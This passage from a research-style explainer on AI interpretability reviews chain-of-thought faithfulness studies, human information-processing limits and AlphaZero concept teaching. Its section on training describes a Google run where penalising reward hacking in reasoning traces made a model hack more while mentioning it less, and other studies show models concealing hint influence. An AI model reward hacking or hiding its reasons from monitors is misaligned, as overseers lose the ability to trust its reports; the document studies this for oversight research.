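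Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted suggestions from a supposed expert or arranged the example questions so that the right answers formed a pattern. The models' answers followed these cues, but their traces didn't mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to run the test on two models trained specifically to write long traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

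Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions drawn from a broad academic exam and a set of graduate-level science problems. Each question had one plain version and six hinted versions, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. In these cases, the trace acknowledged the hint between 39.7 per cent of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to an answer they had supposedly given before (35.5 per cent), followed by hints from a professor (53.9 per cent).

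Low scores are therefore common but not inevitable. Many users never see the trace, though, and only read the answer that follows it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint suggested:

| Where hint-related words appear | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
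| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

By this count, someone who reads only the answer finds no sign of the hint in two thirds of the cases. The most extreme example is OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which used hint-related words in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

### Why the rates depend on the measurement

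The two studies by Young use nearly the same cases but give different impressions of the same models, largely because they measure acknowledgement differently. In the first, a language model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. In the second, a program searched for keywords. Hints from a professor score poorly under the first method but are the most openly acknowledged kind under the second, with only 2.4 per cent of cases lacking any mention. A likely reason is that a trace can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the professor's answer on other grounds. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a strict judge may not.

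When Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by 12.9 percentage points. On the professor hints, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one laboratory reports a score of 25 per cent and another reports 40 per cent, the difference may therefore come more from their classification methods than from the models, so comparisons within a single study are safer.

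Young describes keyword matching as conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also produce false matches. The keywords include "consistent", "source" and "sequence", and a trace of several thousand tokens can easily contain one of these in its ordinary sense. False matches are less likely in the answer, which is much shorter. This difference probably exaggerates the gap between trace and answer, though it can hardly explain why a model scores 93 per cent on the trace and zero on the answer.

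The second study also counts every answer that matches the hint's wrong option as influenced by the hint, even though a model sometimes picks that option unaided. The 12 models answered 35,856 hinted questions. If they would have got a fifth of these wrong anyway, with their mistakes spread evenly across the three wrong options, about 2,400 answers would match the hint by coincidence. That is nearly twice the 1,236 cases with no mention of the hint anywhere, so in some of those cases the trace may have left out the hint because the hint made no difference. Comparing each answer with the plain run, as in step 3 above, removes most of these false alarms.

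### When the trace does part of the work

The hint test looks for causes that are missing from the trace. A separate worry is that the steps in the trace may not affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The alterations included changing a 2 to a 7 and inserting a confident statement that a wrong option was right. If the final answer changed, the altered step had influenced it.

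For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the results followed the difficulty of the task:

| Questions | Correct without tampering | Answer spoiled by the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic exam | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu altered numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the problem from the effect of the alteration. To separate them, they also tested the missing combinations. Altered statements spoiled only 6.5 per cent of the school mathematics answers, while altered numbers spoiled 64.5 per cent of answers to a harder kind of arithmetic. Difficulty evidently matters much more than the type of alteration. The exact figure for the puzzles is less certain, because human annotators thought that 40 per cent of the supposedly spoiled continuations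 in one group of these cases had ignored the altered step.

An unchanged answer after a step in the trace is altered doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the trace. The model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which it can only do if it is using the trace. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Their judge classified between 4 and 89 per cent of the unchanged answers as cases of ignoring the step, depending on how they worded its instructions.

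Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, seem to contradict the finding about school mathematics. They also altered a step and deleted the rest, but then measured at once how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to the best wrong one. If M is this margin, their score is

100 × (M with the intact trace − M with the altered trace) / |M with the intact trace|

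A score of 100 means that the altered step eliminated the preference. On the same set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek coding model both scored above 96. Jia and Mu also tested Llama, and their results probably differ because they let the model keep writing after the alteration, so it could redo the sum. Ye and colleagues made it answer immediately from what was already written. If so, the model uses the trace as working memory and can repair it if allowed to keep writing.

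Gemma got 99 per cent of a set of logic puzzles right, but altering a step in its traces increased its preference for the correct answer by about half, so it must have reached its answers without relying on those steps. Ye and colleagues also found that the most influential step came 70 to 85 per cent of the way through a trace, and that later steps had little effect or a harmful one. On the mathematics problems, the most influential step was the fifth of six, and the only later step may just have restated the result.

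A reader can't tell from a trace alone whether it describes the computation the model did. Anthropic compared traces by Claude 3.5 Haiku for two problems. One needed the square root of 0.64, and the network did compute the square root of 64 on the way. The other needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily calculate. In its trace, the model wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one in the network. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8 to reach 4. The true value is about 0.755. The attribution graph may have missed some of the computation, but changing the suggested answer changed the trace to match, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

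METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful by the standard of the hint test. The experiments on altered steps partly support this. A model can follow a professor's suggestion just by outputting the letter D, which requires no written working. But a model that needs many steps to solve a problem has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and the trace is the obvious place. The hint test therefore covers cases where traces are likely to be least informative. An auditor who suspects a long and difficult plan has more reason to read the trace than one who suspects a simple bias. Even so, as Jia and Mu stress, a trace that constrains the answer need not describe how the network computed each step.

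### Training that changes the trace

If a trace fails the hint test, developers can try to train the model to pass. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward traces that let a reader predict what the model would have done on a different input. They run the model on a question with a cue and again without it. A second language model, the simulator, is given the first trace and answer and must predict the answer without the cue. If the cue changed the answer, the simulator will usually get this right only if the trace shows the cue's influence. Where the simulator fails, the model rewrites its own trace to state that influence, and training then favours the rewritten version over the original. The model may still follow a cue, such as a professor's opinion, as long as the trace shows that it did.

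Hase and Potts scored the results with

√(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared)

A monitor that always or never reports an influence scores zero, and random guessing scores at most 50 per cent. Training raised the score for GPT-OSS-120B by about 35 points. Telling the model how the test worked, or having it reason for longer, helped less. Larger models weren't more faithful before training, but they gained more from it.

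The improvement was narrow. The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points on general follow-up questions, such as the same question about a different substance, and the gains on cues that argue for an option did not carry over to cues that argue against one. A model that had learned to report its reasons in general should have done better on both. This model seems to have learned something closer to a habit of mentioning a certain kind of cue when the cue matters, which would help an auditor who already knew what kind of influence to look for.

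Training can also make traces less faithful without anyone intending it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, hacking-related terms in the traces became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

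If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was declining. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty was the cause. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs. But a model penalized for what it writes can score better either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the incriminating words, and leaving out the words may be much easier to learn.

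### Too little room, no access or no incentive

Although a trace holds far less information than the network's activations, the models had room to give faithful accounts in the space they used for false or incomplete ones. "The professor thinks it's D, so I'll go with D" is ten words long, and the traces in these studies often run to thousands of tokens. Chen and colleagues even found that the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones. The true account of the addition also fits into a sentence or two.

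Lack of access is harder to rule out. A model can always quote a hint in its prompt, but it may not be able to tell whether the hint changed its answer. That depends on what it would have done without the hint, and the network never ran that version. Still, the activations often contain relevant evidence. For example, the simple probe partly separated influential hints from harmless ones, even though descriptions of the same activations never mentioned a hint. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the internal states behind faithful and unfaithful traces. For a Qwen model, the classifier averaged 75 per cent across five sets of questions, compared with about 58 for a language model that judged the text alone and 50 for guessing. The interpretability company Goodfire likewise reports a clear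 internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026).

These results show that an outside tool can find the information in the network, but not that the model can use it when it writes. The training by Hase and Potts is better evidence that it can, because the traces themselves became better at separating the cases where a cue mattered from those where it didn't. If the model had no access to the relevant facts, training should not have helped this much. But a trace comes before the answer, so writing it can change the answer to match. Once a model has written that it will follow the professor, it is more likely to do so, whether or not the professor would have swayed it otherwise. An explanation written after the answer can't change that answer, so success with traces doesn't show that models can learn to give faithful explanations afterwards.

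Incentives explain at least some of the failures. In the Google run, the penalty discouraged mentioning a hack. More often, training gives no reward for mentioning a cause. Chen and colleagues found that when models learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score, their traces mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It reported harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. Both kinds of hint were equally visible and took equally little space to mention. Perhaps the trace has to deal with a harmful hint because it conflicts with the model's working, whereas a helpful hint fits the working already under way.

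The length of a trace becomes a limit when someone wants to know every cause of an answer rather than one in particular. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a trace. Removing these features made the answer less likely, so they helped to produce it, but the trace didn't always mention them. The transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku have about a hundred features active for each token, and a trace that named them all would be unreadable. Any readable trace has to leave most of them out, however the model is trained. But an auditor who suspects one particular cause, such as a postcode, doesn't need the full list, because she can rerun the model with the postcode removed.

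## How much information a person can take in and use

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on postcode can check by rerunning it without the postcode. If she doesn't suspect any particular input, she has to read whatever the tools produce, which can be far more than she has time for. How much she can take in and use depends on how fast people absorb information, which psychologists have tried to measure since the mid-twentieth century. It also depends on her memory, training and deadline, although people often treat all these as a single limit called bandwidth.

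### Bits and channel capacity

A bit, as *Information, Entropy, Life, and the Universe* defines it, is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one square out of eight takes three such questions, or 3 bits. An answer that people could have guessed carries less. If a lender approves 95 applications in 100, each decision conveys only about 0.29 bits on average. The general formula for the average uncertainty about X is

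U(X) = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible value and the sum runs over all of them.

A channel carries information to the extent that its output reduces uncertainty about its input. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives the definition by Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948:

R = [U(X) − U(X | Y)] / t

Here X is the input, Y is the output, t is the time in seconds, and U(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. The channel capacity is the highest rate R that any encoding of the message can achieve.

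Psychologists soon began to treat people as communication channels. In a typical experiment, a person hears or sees one item from a known set, such as a set of tones, and has to identify it. Across many studies, people averaged about 2.5 bits per judgement, enough to reliably tell about six levels apart. A heat map that marks each word's importance with one of 20 shades of red therefore has more shades than most readers can reliably tell apart, unless they compare them side by side.

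### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, conclude that people operate at about 10 bits per second in a wide range of tasks. The two Caltech neuroscientists ran no new experiments for this, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, but combed through earlier studies. Their simplest case is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute:

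2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A keyboard with 30 keys could deliver nearly 5 bits per keystroke if every key were equally likely. English is much more predictable, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character adds only about 1 bit to what a reader could already guess. Typists slow down sharply when typing random letters, which shows that they rely on this predictability. Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the outcome, so hitting a key harder adds no information. At 10 bits per second, the typist in effect picks one of about 1,000 equally likely strings each second (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

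The typist's fingers might be slowing her down, so the researchers also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second. If slow hands were the main limit, looking should have taken a much smaller share of the time.

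| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (1,467 in five minutes) | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

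The highest rates in this table are several times the headline figure. Some of the spread comes from how researchers count bits. Speaking can't be three times as fast as listening, because listeners normally keep up. The listening figure assumes 160 words per minute and 1 bit per character. At that pace, a rate of 39 bits per second would require about 3 bits per character, so the speech study probably assumes listeners are worse at predicting what comes next. The reading figure looks high for a similar reason. At 1 bit per character, it would mean reading 340 to 540 words per minute, whereas adults typically read non-fiction silently at around 240, which is 20 bits per second.

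"Tens of bits per second" is therefore a safer summary than "10 bits per second". The difference hardly matters for explaining a network, because a person would need about an hour and a half to absorb one activation of 57,344 bits at 10 bits per second, and about 19 minutes at 50.

### Criticism of the estimate

The senses take in far more than this. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the optic nerve up to about 100 million. The brain discards nearly all of this information before it reaches the typist's fingers. Critics reply that the brain uses much more of its input than typing speeds suggest.

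The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious signals that control the body, though he accepted it for conscious tasks. He and Pruszynski published a critique in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts perception and behaviour at less than 50 bits per second across a wide range of tasks. Angle works for Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has no commercial reason to understate the rate.

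*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes how both sides can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second about which face to turn. Each turn also involves placing the fingers, keeping a grip and correcting by touch, which takes far more information. Practised movements, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism handle that, so the solver doesn't have to choose any of it. The 10-bit figure measures the choices and excludes the control of the body.

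People might learn unconsciously at a much higher rate than they can report. Zheng and Meister answer this with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens learned perfectly that stripes lay within a 40-degree range of orientations out of 180, they learned only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. This example covers only one kind of learning, so it can't rule out that other kinds of unconscious learning are much faster.

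The dispute matters less for an auditor than it might seem, because following an explanation and comparing it with a case are conscious tasks, and Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for those. It could matter more for what people learn through long practice, such as a Go professional's feel for which shapes will turn out well.

### Reading a description of every position

Suppose that an auditor wants to know what a model was computing while it wrote an answer of 1,000 tokens. A natural language autoencoder gives her a description of the activation at every position in one layer. If each description runs to 500 tokens, she has 500,000 tokens to read, or about 375,000 words at three quarters of a word per token. At 240 words per minute,

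375,000 / 240 ≈ 1,560 minutes ≈ 26 hours

The time depends heavily on how much she asks for:

| What the auditor reads | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 750 | 3 minutes |
| 500 tokens on 5 per cent of positions, one layer | 18,750 | 1.3 hours |
| 130 tokens on every position, one layer | 97,500 | 7 hours |
| 500 tokens on every position, one layer | 375,000 | 26 hours |
| 500 tokens on every position, 28 layers | 10.5 million | 730 hours |

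The last row amounts to 18 working weeks of 40 hours. These times assume an ordinary reading pace and do not include time for thinking, taking notes or checking whether the descriptions are true.

Lawyers and accountants often spend more than twenty-six hours on a single case. If one decision is important enough, an organisation can have someone read everything at one layer. It can't do this for each of the millions of answers a popular chatbot gives, so someone has to choose which ordinary decisions to examine and which parts of them to read.

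### Four limits that "bandwidth" combines

Besides reading speed and total time, three other limits could stop the auditor. The width of the interface limits how fast information can reach her through her eyes, her ears or a device. Working memory limits how many things she can compare at once, and background knowledge determines whether she can make sense of what she reads. An explanation can easily fit within one of these limits and exceed another.

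Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later argued for about four. One item can contain a lot of information. The digits 178919142001 are twelve items to most people, but only three to someone who notices the years 1789, 1914 and 2001. So the limit is on the number of familiar units, called chunks, and not directly on the number of bits.

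The limit on how much a person can keep in mind becomes a problem when the parts of an explanation interact. A lender's network might use 100 facts about each applicant. If each fact takes ten words to state, a person can read the list in about four minutes. But if any two facts can combine to change the decision, there are 4,950 pairs to consider, and nobody can keep 100 facts in mind while working through all the pairs.

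Background knowledge affects how long an explanation has to be. In Go, a ladder is a zigzag chase across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps extending them. Someone who has never seen a ladder would need to be told every move. Each move is one of 361 points, which takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so a ladder of 30 moves takes about 255 bits. Two experienced players might share a vocabulary of 1,000 Go terms. If all the terms are equally likely, one player can say "ladder" in about 10 bits and give the starting point in another 8.5, and the other can work out the moves. The message is less than a tenth as long because both players already know the pattern.

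Jiang makes the same point about conversation, where a few words are enough because the speakers already share a language, a history and a situation. Such brevity depends on both sides having the same pattern in mind. If something inside a Go network only resembles what players call "influence", a machine could still describe it with that word, and players would fill in the wrong details.

Several remedies can loosen these limits, but none of them helps equally with all four:

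| Limit | Diagrams | Asking questions | Training | Teams | Brain–computer interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the interface | Somewhat | No, but less has to get through | Slightly | Yes, each member adds a channel | Mainly for people with paralysis or damaged senses |
| Working memory | Yes, the page keeps items in view | Yes, one issue at a time | Yes, through larger chunks | Little, since nobody holds the whole | No evidence |
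| Background knowledge | Little | Yes, if someone can answer | Yes, often over years | Yes, by adding specialists | No known method |
| Total time | Somewhat | Greatly, with a good question | Yes, but learning takes time first | Yes, if the work divides | No evidence |

A diagram helps because readers can look back at an item instead of remembering it. They can also see at a glance that two things connect, which might take several sentences to explain. But attribution graphs are diagrams too, and they can have tens of thousands of arrows even after pruning. A diagram also can't replace missing knowledge, as Yudkowsky's example of the eleventh-century builder and the air conditioner suggests.

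Asking questions can save far more time. Suppose the model detected at some point in its answer that a tool had returned a wrong result, and every later description mentions the error. The auditor wants to find when this happened. She reads the description at position 500. If it mentions the error, she tries position 250, and if not, position 750. By halving the range each time, she finds the place after about ten descriptions, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. This takes about 16 minutes instead of 26 hours. The method fails if the descriptions are unreliable or if the model picks up the information and then drops it. She also has to know what to ask, whereas from a lecture she might learn about something that had never occurred to her.

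Training can greatly increase how much a person retains. The memory champion who learned the order of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds still knew it five minutes later. Such competitors usually imagine walking a familiar route and placing the cards along it, which lets them store the order in long-term memory instead of holding all 52 cards in working memory. Even with this training, the champion took in only about 18 bits per second. Learning a subject in depth takes much longer than learning this technique, but it helps more with explanations, because a short message can then refer to more patterns that the person already knows.

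Ten auditors could divide the 26 hours of reading between them and finish in under three. But if the description at position 40 contradicts the one at position 900, no reader will have seen both. The auditors would have to summarise their parts for each other, at the speed of speech, and each summary would leave things out. A team works better when the parts are fairly independent, or when its members know different things, as when a doctor and a statistician together judge an explanation that neither could judge alone.

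### Whether a wider interface would help

Elon Musk has argued that people need a direct connection between brain and computer to keep up with AI, and his company Neuralink develops implants for this purpose. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are too slow. They predict that his brain would communicate with the computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could do as well with a telephone.

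The strongest support for Musk's side is that nobody has measured how fast people think independently of their senses and muscles, which Jiang acknowledges despite being sceptical of large gains. All the rates in the table come from people using their senses and muscles, so people could have a faster internal stream of plans and ideas that they never express. Wider interfaces also have a practical use even if thought is slow. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* argues for recording large amounts of neural data. Jiang agrees that picking out a few bits per second of intention from noisy brain activity may require recording at a far higher rate.

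Existing devices can't show whether such a stream exists, because they are slower than healthy hands and voices. One implant that Zheng and Meister cite decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Another decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute, about half the typist's speed. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured between 0.3 and 0.5 bits per second for one interface and about 5 to 6 for a mouse. These devices can still be of great value to people who can't move or speak.

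Explanations travel from the machine to the person, and the case for a wider interface is much weaker in that direction. The optic nerve can carry about 100 million bits per second, five million times the rate at which people take in text. More raw capacity is not enough, or a larger screen would have solved the problem. The brain also seems to handle meaning one thread at a time. At a noisy party people can follow one conversation but not several, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that nobody knows why they can't. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, said in the same article that neural engineering may never overcome the limit.

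Zheng and Meister's evidence from retinal implants is less convincing. Companies have implanted electrodes in the eyes of blind people to feed in signals from a camera, and after decades of work all the patients remain legally blind. Zheng and Meister conclude that it would be better to describe the scene in words, since people extract only about 10 bits per second from it anyway. But a healthy retina also sends the brain a rich image, and people see well with it. The implants may have failed because they were too crude, which would be a problem with the interface rather than with the brain's processing.

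No device has yet written facts or abstract concepts straight into a person's brain, bypassing the senses, and Jiang leaves open whether one ever could. Jiang argues that this wouldn't work for physical skills, because a pattern of activity copied from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, and people acquire that fit through practice. Stimulation might speed up the practice.

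On present evidence, the main bottleneck for explanations is probably how fast the brain can process information, rather than how fast the eyes can take it in. Researchers could test this by teaching the same unfamiliar material to two groups of people with normal sight, one through text and diagrams and the other with the help of an implant, and then testing both on new cases. If the implant group learned several times faster, that would be strong evidence for Musk's view.

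### Whether explanations help people catch errors

How fast people take in information doesn't show whether they can use an explanation once they have read it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. It used either two features, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

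In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they were no more inclined to follow the model than other participants were, even though most people would have estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better by copying it.

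The model also added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't, even though the flaw was visible in the weights. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model came closest to the actual price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

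In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights again did worse when there was no warning, but the warning essentially eliminated this disadvantage.

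Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overloaded people and made them overlook unusual apartments. Anyone can read two weights in a few seconds, so it seems more likely that the weights drew attention to the model's arithmetic and away from the apartment than that they contained too many bits. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their own guess of what the model would predict. That can't fully explain the effect, because it remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess. The warning gave people little more than one bit of information, whether the apartment was unusual, and it helped them more than seeing how the model worked. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. In practice, someone would first have to build a system to detect them.

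Explanations reduced overreliance in some of the experiments by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong AI suggestions that people accepted. They gave 731 people mazes with four possible exits, one of them correct, and a simulated AI that suggested an exit. In the main experiments the suggestion was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the AI's path through the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

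In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 × 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how much effort the highlighted path saves. In a small maze, finding the exit is about as easy as checking the path. In a large maze, following a highlighted line and looking for a wall is much easier than searching for the exit.

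The later studies support this account. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when people could earn more for a right answer. In one version, the explanation gave the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace on the maze. These directions contain about the same information as a highlighted line along the route, but they take much more effort to use. A limit stated only in bits per second would not reflect this difference.

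The effort of checking may also explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one, people answered questions about a text with help from written explanations, but checking these took about as much effort as reading the text. Designers can instead make people think harder, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. Participants also performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

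The highlighted path through a maze worked as a certificate, evidence that makes an answer much easier to confirm than to find, because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. The weights in the apartment price model gave a faithful account of how it calculated a price, but to see that the price was too high, people also had to think about what a third bathroom is worth in an apartment with one bedroom.

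The maze experiments were also unusually favourable to explanations, because the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. In real systems, a wrong answer may come without one. For example, when a model takes a wrong answer from a professor's remark and then gives good chemical reasons for it, the reader may find no faulty step.

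## What people have learned from superhuman game programs

The people in the maze and apartment experiments spent minutes with an unfamiliar system. Chess and Go professionals have trained with superhuman programs for years, their careers depend on how well they play, and researchers can score every move they make. These games are therefore a good place to look for evidence that people can learn from superhuman systems.

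### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero also taught itself chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found close matches in the program's network for many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that players don't already have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

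They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably call for something the program learned late in its training. For each one, the researchers compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it had rated as worse. They assumed that some concept made the difference, and that this concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. If z⁺ is the activation at one step of the chosen line, and z⁻ is the activation at the same step of a worse line, then v must satisfy

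v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

so that the chosen line never contains less of the concept. (The inequality is the other way round for plans that avoid something.) Where many directions fit, the researchers took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to involve only a few of the numbers in the activation.

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or did not apply beyond one position. To find the teachable ones, the researchers collected more positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They then compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions.

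To find which concepts were new, the researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector v more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first test, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

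*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated moves, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

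| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. As a result, several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. After studying the line, the grandmaster called the detour clever and explained in ordinary chess terms what it gains. The grandmaster solved none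 of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

### How much the scores prove

With only four players and 103 answers, luck could account for much of the result. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

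The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues accept that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely with professionals, who look for such moves anyway. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they ruled out this effect by also training it on random positions. They could have done the same with people by showing some of them AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

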